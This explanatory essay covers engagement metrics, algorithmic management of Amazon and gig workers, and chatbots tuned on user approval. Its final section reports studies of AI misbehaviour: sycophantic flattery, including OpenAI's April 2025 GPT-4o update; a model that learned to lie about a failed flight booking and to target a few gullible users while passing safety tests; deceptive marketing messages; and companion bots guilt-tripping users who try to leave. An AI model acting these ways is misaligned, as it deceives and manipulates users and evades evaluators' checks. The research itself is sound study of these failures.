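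Reviews that combine such trials disagree. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations from using social media less, which was not statistically significant. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence, with 4,674 people, and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe social media harms teenagers, object that Ferguson's average mixes breaks of a day with breaks of several weeks. People may feel worse at first, as they do when giving up any habit, and better later. This is reasonable, but the two largest trials lasted six weeks and still found very small effects.

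Meta also ran a deactivation study. According to a court filing by American school districts suing the company, reported by Reuters in November 2025, a 2020 project called Mercury found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The districts accuse Meta of stopping the research and burying the result. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was flawed because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. More may emerge, because the highest local court in Washington, D.C. has let stand orders for Meta to disclose communications about its research on young users, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

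Stone's objection applies to every study of this kind, because participants know they have deactivated their accounts, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But this bias would make the true benefit smaller than the estimates in the table, which are already close to zero. Expectations also can't explain changes in behaviour as easily as changes in mood.

One way to estimate the feed's effect more closely is to remove only the feed from the platform. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* tried this with a browser extension in a six-week experiment on 58 students. Those without a newsfeed found it easier to stay on task, but some worried about missing things. The study was small and concerned self-control, but the same design could test the feed's effect on friendship, because participants keep their messages and invitations.

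Another gap in these trials is that participants leave while their friends stay. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied what happened when whole campuses joined, by comparing American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because seeing so much of other people's lives led them to compare themselves unfavourably. Facebook reached these colleges before it launched its News Feed in September 2006, so engagement-based ranking can't explain the harm.

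### Streaks, like counts and match scores

Some features attach a number to a friendship. Snapchat's Snapstreak counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other Snaps, and it resets to zero if either friend misses a day. Two people who have been in touch on 200 of the past 201 days can therefore have the same count as two who have never spoken. Snapchat lets users restore some lost streaks for a fee.

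The evidence on streaks between friends comes from surveys and interviews. Teenagers interviewed by Dayana Hristova and colleagues (2020) treated streaks partly as a game with its own rules. In a 2023 survey of young adolescents, Clara van Essen and Joris Van Ouytsel found that streaks were associated with problematic smartphone use and fear of missing out, though this may be because anxious teenagers keep more streaks. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) ran experiments, but on streaks in activities such as learning and exercise. People were less likely to continue after an app showed them a broken streak than an unbroken one, even if they had done the same amount. If friendships work the same way, a streak could keep two people in touch for months and then make them less likely to write after one missed day. Snapchat could test this by hiding the count from random pairs of friends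 and tracking how often they talk.

Hae Yeon Lee and colleagues (2020) had more than 600 American teenagers make profiles on what looked like a new social network, then randomly gave them few or many likes. Those who got few felt more rejected, especially if other students had bullied them. From 2019, Instagram hid the like counts on other people's posts from some users. Instagram's staff saw no change in overall well-being, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, and the company made hiding the counts optional.

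These results are more compatible than they first appear. The Instagram test removed comparison with other people, but users could still see how many likes their own posts had received, which is what bothered Lee's participants. The test also measured only how people felt. Testing Nguyen's argument that likes replace people's own reasons for talking would require studying what they say to each other and why.

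Dating apps score people too, usually in secret. Tinder once used a version of the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong player earns more points than beating a weak one. A "yes" from a popular user raised a person's score more than a "yes" from an unpopular one, and the app tended to show people others with similar scores. Users could not see their scores, so they had little chance to adopt them as a goal, but the scores affected whom they met. Tinder said in 2019 that it no longer relied on the system.

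A successful match can reduce a dating app's engagement, since two people who fall in love may both delete the app. That gives the company a reason to keep people looking, but it doesn't prove that any company makes matches worse on purpose. An app that never produced couples would soon lose its reputation.

Ravi Bapna and colleagues (2016) gave 50,000 randomly chosen users of a dating site the ability to view profiles anonymously. These users viewed more profiles but got fewer matches, because the people they viewed no longer learned of their interest. A team that counted only profile views would have called the feature a success. In simulated dating experiments by Tila Pronk and Jaap Denissen (2020), people were about 27 per cent less likely to accept the last potential partner they saw than the first. Neither study followed people long enough to learn whether their relationships were better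 or worse.

### Contact that would not otherwise happen

Many people would have no contact with some of their friends if they didn't see their posts. Someone who has moved abroad can learn from Facebook that an old neighbour has had a baby, and send a message they wouldn't otherwise have thought to send. The FTC cites a 2024 Pew survey in which over 90 per cent of Facebook users and over 80 per cent of Instagram users said they used the apps to keep up with friends and family. By the agency's count, more than a hundred million Americans still post on the two apps each month. Friends' posts can matter more to people than their share of viewing time suggests, since it takes only a few seconds to read that a friend is ill.

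Platforms also help people find new relationships. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) estimated that 39 per cent of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online. In Pew's 2025 report on American teenagers, 74 per cent said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, down from 80 per cent in 2022, and 52 per cent said it gave them people who could support them through tough times, down from 67 per cent. These answers are opinions, and a teenager whose friends all use Instagram can't know how connected they would feel if none of them did.

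The kind of contact seems to matter. Moira Burke and Robert Kraut (2016) combined surveys of 1,910 Facebook users with records of their activity. People's well-being tended to improve when close friends had written them comments or messages, but likes and posts meant for a wide audience showed no such link. The study was observational, so the link may exist partly because friends write more to somebody whose life is going well. In a small experiment, Fenne große Deters and Matthias Mehl (2013) asked some students to post more status updates than usual for a week. The students felt less lonely because they felt more in touch with their friends, and the effect did not depend on how many friends replied.

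## What happens when work is directed by efficiency scores?

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, time or score work, or to discipline workers. Ride-hailing and delivery apps offer a driver or courier each job, set its pay and ask the customer for a rating. In some call centres, software prompts agents during a call to change their tone of voice. In warehouses, handheld scanners record what each worker handles and when, and managers use the resulting scores to warn or dismiss people. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon warehouses based on two years of ethnographic research and 16 interviews, describes warehouses and call centres as perhaps the most closely monitored workplaces outside the app economy.

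When an employer sets an efficiency score as a target, workers who miss it can lose pay or their job. Users of an engagement-ranked feed can ignore the score behind it and close the app if they dislike it, but workers need another income before they can easily leave. Staying and meeting the target is therefore even weaker evidence of what people want than time spent on a feed. Workers may also change how they work without surrogation (treating the score as the goal itself), since they can think the number is foolish and still need to meet it.

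### Counting the seconds between scans

Much of the public evidence about Amazon comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee that oversees labour. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas, but workers who store, pick and pack items described hourly rates that they had to meet. These are the highest they reported for some common tasks in warehouses with robots:

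| Task | Expected items or packages per hour | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| Putting items into storage | 350 | 10 |
| Picking items out of storage | 450 | 8 |
| Sealing small packages by machine | 600 | 6 |

A worker who handles 600 packages an hour repeats the same movements 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Amazon also measures "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and time spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine counted towards that average.

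A third measure records idle time. One morning in December 2023, an employee had 48 unexplained idle minutes and told a manager that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Nearly 500 workers sent their stories to the committee, whose staff interviewed 135 people. Amazon objects that this is a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 American workers. The way these people were chosen is a bigger problem than their number. A random sample of 135 could be quite informative, but people who write to a Senate inquiry are likely to have had unusually bad experiences. However, the company's own documents confirm much of what these people said about monitoring and discipline.

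### How a target can tighten

Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for things like the season. It argues that they are reasonable because most of the team is already meeting them. But if people speed up to meet a target, they raise the team's average and therefore the next target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose five workers pick 240, 270, 300, 330 and 360 items an hour, an average of 300. The company sets each week's target at 95 per cent of the previous week's average, so the first target is 285. The two slowest workers speed up to 285 and the others keep their pace. The average rises to 312, so the next target is 296. The table shows the targets over several weeks under this rule and under a stricter one that sets the target at the full average.

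| Week | Target at 95% of last week's average | Target at last week's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 285 | 300 |
| 3 | 296 | 318 |
| 4 | 301 | 329 |
| 5 | 303 | 335 |
| Eventually | 305 | 360 |

Under the first rule, three of the five workers had beaten the first target before the company set it. The slowest worker still ends up picking 27 per cent faster than at the start, although the fastest has not sped up. Under the stricter rule, everyone eventually has to match the fastest worker. These invented rules are simpler than Amazon's, and targets would fall if tired workers slowed down or the fastest ones left. A series of weekly targets from one site would show whether they rise this way there.

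Workers could keep targets from rising by holding back, but when the target depends on a large team's average, one person has little reason to. If one of 1,000 pickers handles ten fewer items an hour, the average falls by only a hundredth of an item. Workers have a much stronger reason to hold back when their manager bases a personal target on their own past record. One worker told the committee that people who hit their target are pushed "to beat your best number".

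Ranking workers against each other adds pressure even if the target stays the same. Amazon may discipline the slowest 5 per cent of people doing the same job at the same site. If everyone works 10 per cent faster, the same people are still at the bottom. In 2020 it flagged these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, which would exclude most people who fell slightly behind. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. Amazon says dismissals under the system are very rare.

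### Raising the score without doing more work

Some people work faster. Many Amazon workstations have games in which players advance by completing tasks quickly, and according to an internal auditing program, workers who use them become 20 per cent more productive over time than those who don't. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed anyone up. The difference may be partly due to who chooses to play, since people who enjoy competing on speed might have improved anyway.

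Others improve the number instead. Workers told Cheon and Erickson about several tricks:

- A picker who gets a route with long walks between items logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in to a better one.
- Someone with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelves the whole pile. The system records very fast work, but a miscount leaves the stock records wrong.
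- Pickers start with light items, such as chocolate bars, to build up a high rate before they have to fetch a popcorn machine.

The first trick passes the bad route to a colleague. The second may be a better way to shelve books than the official one, so gaming a measure does not always waste effort. Managers are also scored, and one interviewee said some managers hid workers' hours in the system to make their own throughput look better.

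Employees also have reason to neglect work that the system doesn't count, as the economics of multitask incentives predicts. An Amazon trainer said she had to enter a special code because the computer otherwise showed her "doing nothing" while she taught people. Safety precautions also take time that the system doesn't count. Amazon tells workers to fetch a step stool for high shelves and to lift loads of 50 to 100 pounds in pairs, but workers told the committee that they often skipped both to keep up their rate.

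Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes coordinated to raise their pay. Uber raises fares where passengers outnumber available drivers, so a group of drivers can log off together, wait for the app to register a shortage and log back in at the higher price. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson (2017) found drivers in London and New York discussing this tactic. The interviews and forum posts they studied show that drivers tried it, but not how often it worked. The tactic requires cooperation, because a driver who stays logged in collects the higher fares without giving up any work.

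Kusk and Bossen's study of food delivery, as summarised by Cheon and Erickson, found that couriers adjusted which jobs they took, when they worked and what they rode, often with advice from other couriers. Couriers who are paid per delivery can also earn more by riding faster. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward (2019) interviewed and surveyed British couriers and drivers, who described tiredness, distraction from their phones and pressure to speed. Piece rates would create some of that pressure even if a human dispatcher handed out the jobs, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

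### The dispute over speed and injuries

The committee calculated that in each of the seven years up to 2023, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in the rest of the industry. Amazon compares itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own have an average of 1,400. It also reports that between 2019 and 2023, injuries requiring more than first aid fell by 28 per cent and injuries causing absence fell by 75 per cent.

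These comparisons cannot show whether speed causes injuries. The company argues that if it did, injuries would have risen as deliveries got faster. But it also says deliveries got faster because it stored products closer to customers, not because people worked harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of the pace of work inside a warehouse, and the fall in injuries doesn't show whether a faster pace is dangerous.

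An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria used data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks in 2020, when the company stopped disciplining people for slowness and gave them unlimited unpaid time off because of the pandemic. The researchers concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. The team asked to keep the policies while it continued its research, but senior leaders refused. They wanted ways to cut injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

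Soteria's evidence has weaknesses. Someone with a sore back may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury a week later, in which case the injury caused the warning. The pandemic also changed much else about warehouse work. When the team later calculated how pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries, the solution included far more unpaid time off and far more written warnings, even though the same report had linked warnings to injuries. The team's model may therefore not have separated causes from coincidences.

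Amazon says that its economists found the study flawed and that the company never used it. After six weeks of testimony, a Washington State judge ruled that the state regulator had not proved that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, and an appeal did not overturn the ruling. That leaves open whether a slower pace would prevent injuries. Amazon could test this by lowering the target at randomly chosen sites for several months. In a 2021 pilot of job rotation at one warehouse, muscle and joint injuries halved when pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task.

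### Helping a colleague

Helping can lower a worker's own score. At Amazon, someone who stops to help lift a heavy box may accumulate idle time, and one worker asked the committee how likely anyone was to take that risk. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) argues that people may also share less information if the system doesn't reward sharing, but it provides no measurements.

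Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, tested whether management by an algorithm makes people less willing to help even when helping carries no penalty. They registered their plans in advance and ran five studies with 3,153 people. In the main experiment, which they describe in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), they paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned the workers to guidance and evaluation by either an algorithm or a person, then asked them to advise others on writing good slogans.

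Workers managed by an algorithm gave roughly 20 per cent less advice than other workers, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good, so a company that measured only slogans would have noticed no difference. Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference in advice to objectification, meaning that people managed by algorithms come to see others more as objects or tools.

In another of their studies, participants read about a workplace where an algorithm assisted a human manager. Their motivation to help fell if the algorithm evaluated performance, but not if it planned schedules. This suggests that the drop comes from having a machine score people, and that companies could automate rotas without causing it. But participants were responding to a description, and they might behave differently after months in such a job.

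The slogan experiment measured real behaviour, but participants were advising strangers rather than colleagues, who know each other and may return favours. The researchers also surveyed logistics workers and found that those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help, except where workers socialised regularly. Other differences between friendlier workplaces and the rest could explain that exception.

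No direct replication appears to have been published. The closest experiment is Abel, Dawi and colleagues' *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, in which 1,491 American volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity. Those with little commitment to the cause put in 11 to 14 per cent less effort when an AI system evaluated their work. This supports the idea that machine evaluation weakens generosity in some people, but the experiment tested effort for a charity, not help for a co-worker.

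Interviews with Amazon workers partly fit the objectification account. A worker who had helped run a picking team told Cheon and Erickson that on busy days she stopped thinking of everyone as a person because she was calculating how much the team could pick. Yet the tracking system also gave workers a reason to help each other. One said he arranged for a friend at the next station to scan an item for him every few minutes so that he could take a break without setting off an alert.

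### Ratings and the people who give them

A customer's rating of one job affects the worker's next one. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* suggests that workers may therefore manage the emotions they show to customers. For example, a driver might stay cheerful with a rude passenger. This is a theoretical claim that the paper did not measure.

Better evidence exists on how customers rate workers. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden (2022) studied a large online labour market and found that public ratings rose gradually because employers did not want to harm the people they rated. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a customer who gives four for decent work may seriously harm that worker without meaning to.

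Ratings can also let customers' prejudice affect workers' pay. Tristan Botelho and colleagues (2025) studied a home-repair platform on which customers gave non-white workers slightly lower star ratings, and those workers earned about 91 cents for each dollar that white workers earned. When the platform replaced the five stars with a thumbs up or down, the racial gap in ratings disappeared. Customers with a mild bias could no longer express it by taking off one star, even if their attitudes stayed the same.

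In call centres, software can make conversations more pleasant. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. But agents could ignore the suggestions, so the result does not show what happens when software sets their targets.

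### Where measurement helps

Measuring workers' output can raise it without any threat of punishment. *A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) studied an Indian garment factory that installed electronic counters on two of its nine trouser lines and one of its three jacket lines in late 2012. Workers scanned each garment and could see their own output and efficiency in real time. The factory did not tie pay or discipline to the numbers. It chose those lines because they were nearest the engineers' offices, not because of their expected productivity, and the researchers compared changes on them with changes on the other lines.

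Productivity rose on the trouser lines and fell on the jacket line. A pair of trousers took about 29 minutes of work by the factory's standard, and a jacket about 88. Workers doing simple jobs on trousers thought the piece count was a fair measure of their work, and many turned it into a private game against their own record. One said the machine had made a dull job enjoyable. Workers sewing jackets cared about avoiding wrinkles and getting the shape right, and felt the count reduced them to a number. They couldn't easily ignore it, and one compared it to a game that wasn't fun.

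The trial had only one jacket line, so something else that happened on that line could explain the fall. The researchers therefore also compared simple and complex tasks within the trouser lines, and Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* reports that the data supported the same conclusion. The trouser result is nearly the reverse of Etkin's finding that counting makes pastimes less enjoyable, perhaps because counting makes a hobby feel like work but makes monotonous work feel more like a game.

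Software that hands out work job by job also lets people choose their hours. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Uber, used the company's data to estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have on fixed schedules. The estimate measures the value of flexibility, which a platform could offer without close scoring. Cheon and Erickson report that some women in gig work told researchers that tracking made them feel safer.

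A score could reduce favouritism by applying the same standard to everyone, but the Amazon interviews suggest that managers still have plenty of discretion over whether to excuse idle time and correct the system's mistakes. When the system wrongly recorded one worker as taking an hour-long break, she avoided trouble because she got on well with her managers, and she thought others might not have been so lucky.

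Studies disagree on how people feel about AI managers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. It also describes five other studies in which people felt they had lower status when managed by an algorithm.

Workers may be worse off under an AI manager even if they accept it calmly. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40 per cent, yet workers were just as motivated and thought their treatment just as fair, apparently because a machine's judgement upset them less. An employer who relied on complaints to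 detect unfair scoring would have been unlikely to notice it.

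## Do chatbots tuned to please users have the same effects?

Users give feedback on chatbots when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, pick the better of two answers, or stop coming back. Developers tune chatbots on this feedback, which can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Approval and use are different targets

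A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers. The developer later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight the developer gives each measure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to miss their sister's wedding. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has an 80 per cent chance. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 1.05 to 1.00. If the developer doubles the weight on approval, the flattering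 answer scores higher, by 1.40 to 1.30.

A developer can also tune a chatbot to increase use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Robert Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did this. The researchers trained a scoring model on signs of whether people kept chatting, then used it to discard the chatbot's low-scoring replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in August 2025 that it did not judge its success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people returned each day, week or month.

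Users' approval of a chatbot doesn't always match how often they use it. Someone may give a thumbs-up to an excellent answer about tax and not need another until next year. Someone else may keep returning to a companion chatbot that upsets them. Evidence that people like flattery is therefore not enough to show that it brings them back, and more visits don't necessarily mean that people approve of what they get.

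### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

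The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially judged that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not report retraining the model with each change removed, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

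Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests and an A/B test on a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI went ahead because the users in the A/B test liked the model. By the Sunday after the launch, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored an earlier version over the following day.

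The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it partly measured how much the answers pleased users. Training on that signal would therefore improve the test results too. The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that people given the new version were also more likely to return each day. If so, approval and use rose together in this case, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

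### How much chatbots flatter

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let some users try new models early, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. OpenAI ran that test itself, and other measures of sycophancy give much higher figures.

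Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.
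- On 6,560 statements about lying, breaking the law or other harmful conduct, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, seems to be the average of these three numbers, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. The paper reports no human rate for the third set. The first and third rates also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies were counted.

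The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, so every disagreement with the readers counted as flattery, and a model that answered at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The advice questions are better evidence, because human advisers answered the same questions and endorsed far fewer actions than the models did.

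Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint, and included GPT-5. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, so flattery did not begin with the April update. All 11 models now have successors, and the averages may not apply to those newer models.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn if a developer trained it directly on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to give more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle several times.

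Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do so.

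The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in that second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it gave everyone else ordinary advice. It also learned to tell the two groups apart when their descriptions differed in ways other than gullibility.

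Such a model would be hard to detect. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of the susceptible 2 per cent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement.

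Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but not reliably. The booking assistant stopped lying about flights and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how many real users would reward such replies. They also cover approval only within one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise conversations of up to ten steps, the training became too unstable to increase the harm further.

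### Models that compete for an audience

Companies also use language models to write adverts, campaign messages and posts, which have to please an audience rather than the person using the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience's approval. Each model wrote pairs of messages about real products, election candidates or news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In the version shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons for its choices.

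The trained model then competed against its original version, so a 50 per cent win rate would be a tie. Another AI model checked the messages for misrepresented products or false claims.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
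| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper reports Qwen's increase on social media as 188.6 per cent, which is correct but makes a rise of about three messages in a hundred sound very large. A message counted if it contained a single false detail, such as a bombing death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78. Small rates could still matter for a company that sends millions of messages, and the rates rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

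The results do not show that deception won over the audience. Qwen's sales messages became more deceptive but won almost no extra contests, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive. Training on the winners may have made the models write more vividly, with invented details as a side effect. In a check, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people prefer, but the check did not test whether the false details affected them.

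### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much flattering replies changed their answers on 7-point scales.

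| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing a conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. A warmer tone did not significantly change these results, nor did telling participants that a person had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

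These figures compare flattery with disapproval. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people softening after criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, by having a second model remove affirming language from its replies. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. The study didn't measure willingness to apologise, but it suggests that criticism may have produced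 much of the effect in the earlier experiments.

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, with prompts designed around questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot finished less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference was 0.20 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The sycophantic chatbot group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

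Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by others than by the AI, while for those who used the sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points. But the drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, and it came from conversations chosen because flattery could do harm in them, so someone who mostly asks for recipes might see no effect.

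In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. These results are good evidence that people approve of flattering chatbots, but weaker evidence that they use them more, because no one tracked whether these people came back.

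### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The team had a language model play the user on six popular apps. After four replies from the chatbot, the model said something like "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 responses from each app, and two of the researchers checked all 1,200 for emotional manipulation.

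About four in ten responses to users' goodbyes were manipulative. Some suggested that the companion would suffer if the user left, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. In later experiments with real people, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept writing mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, and some tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

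This is the reverse of the evidence on flattery, because people stayed longer without liking the experience more. A team that counted messages would have kept the feature, while one that relied on ratings might have dropped it. The audit can't show why the apps responded this way. Their makers might have tuned them for longer sessions, written clingy characters on purpose, or used models that had learned from fiction how hurt lovers say goodbye.

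### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whatever their condition.

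Heavy users may already have been lonely, and the trial could not rule this out because participants chose how much to chat. In a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and this use may then have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Following people over time helps to establish which came first, but a divorce or a move to a new city could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

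A much larger experiment avoids this problem by assigning chatbot use at random. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, and those asked to chat enjoyed the conversations. But they also became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

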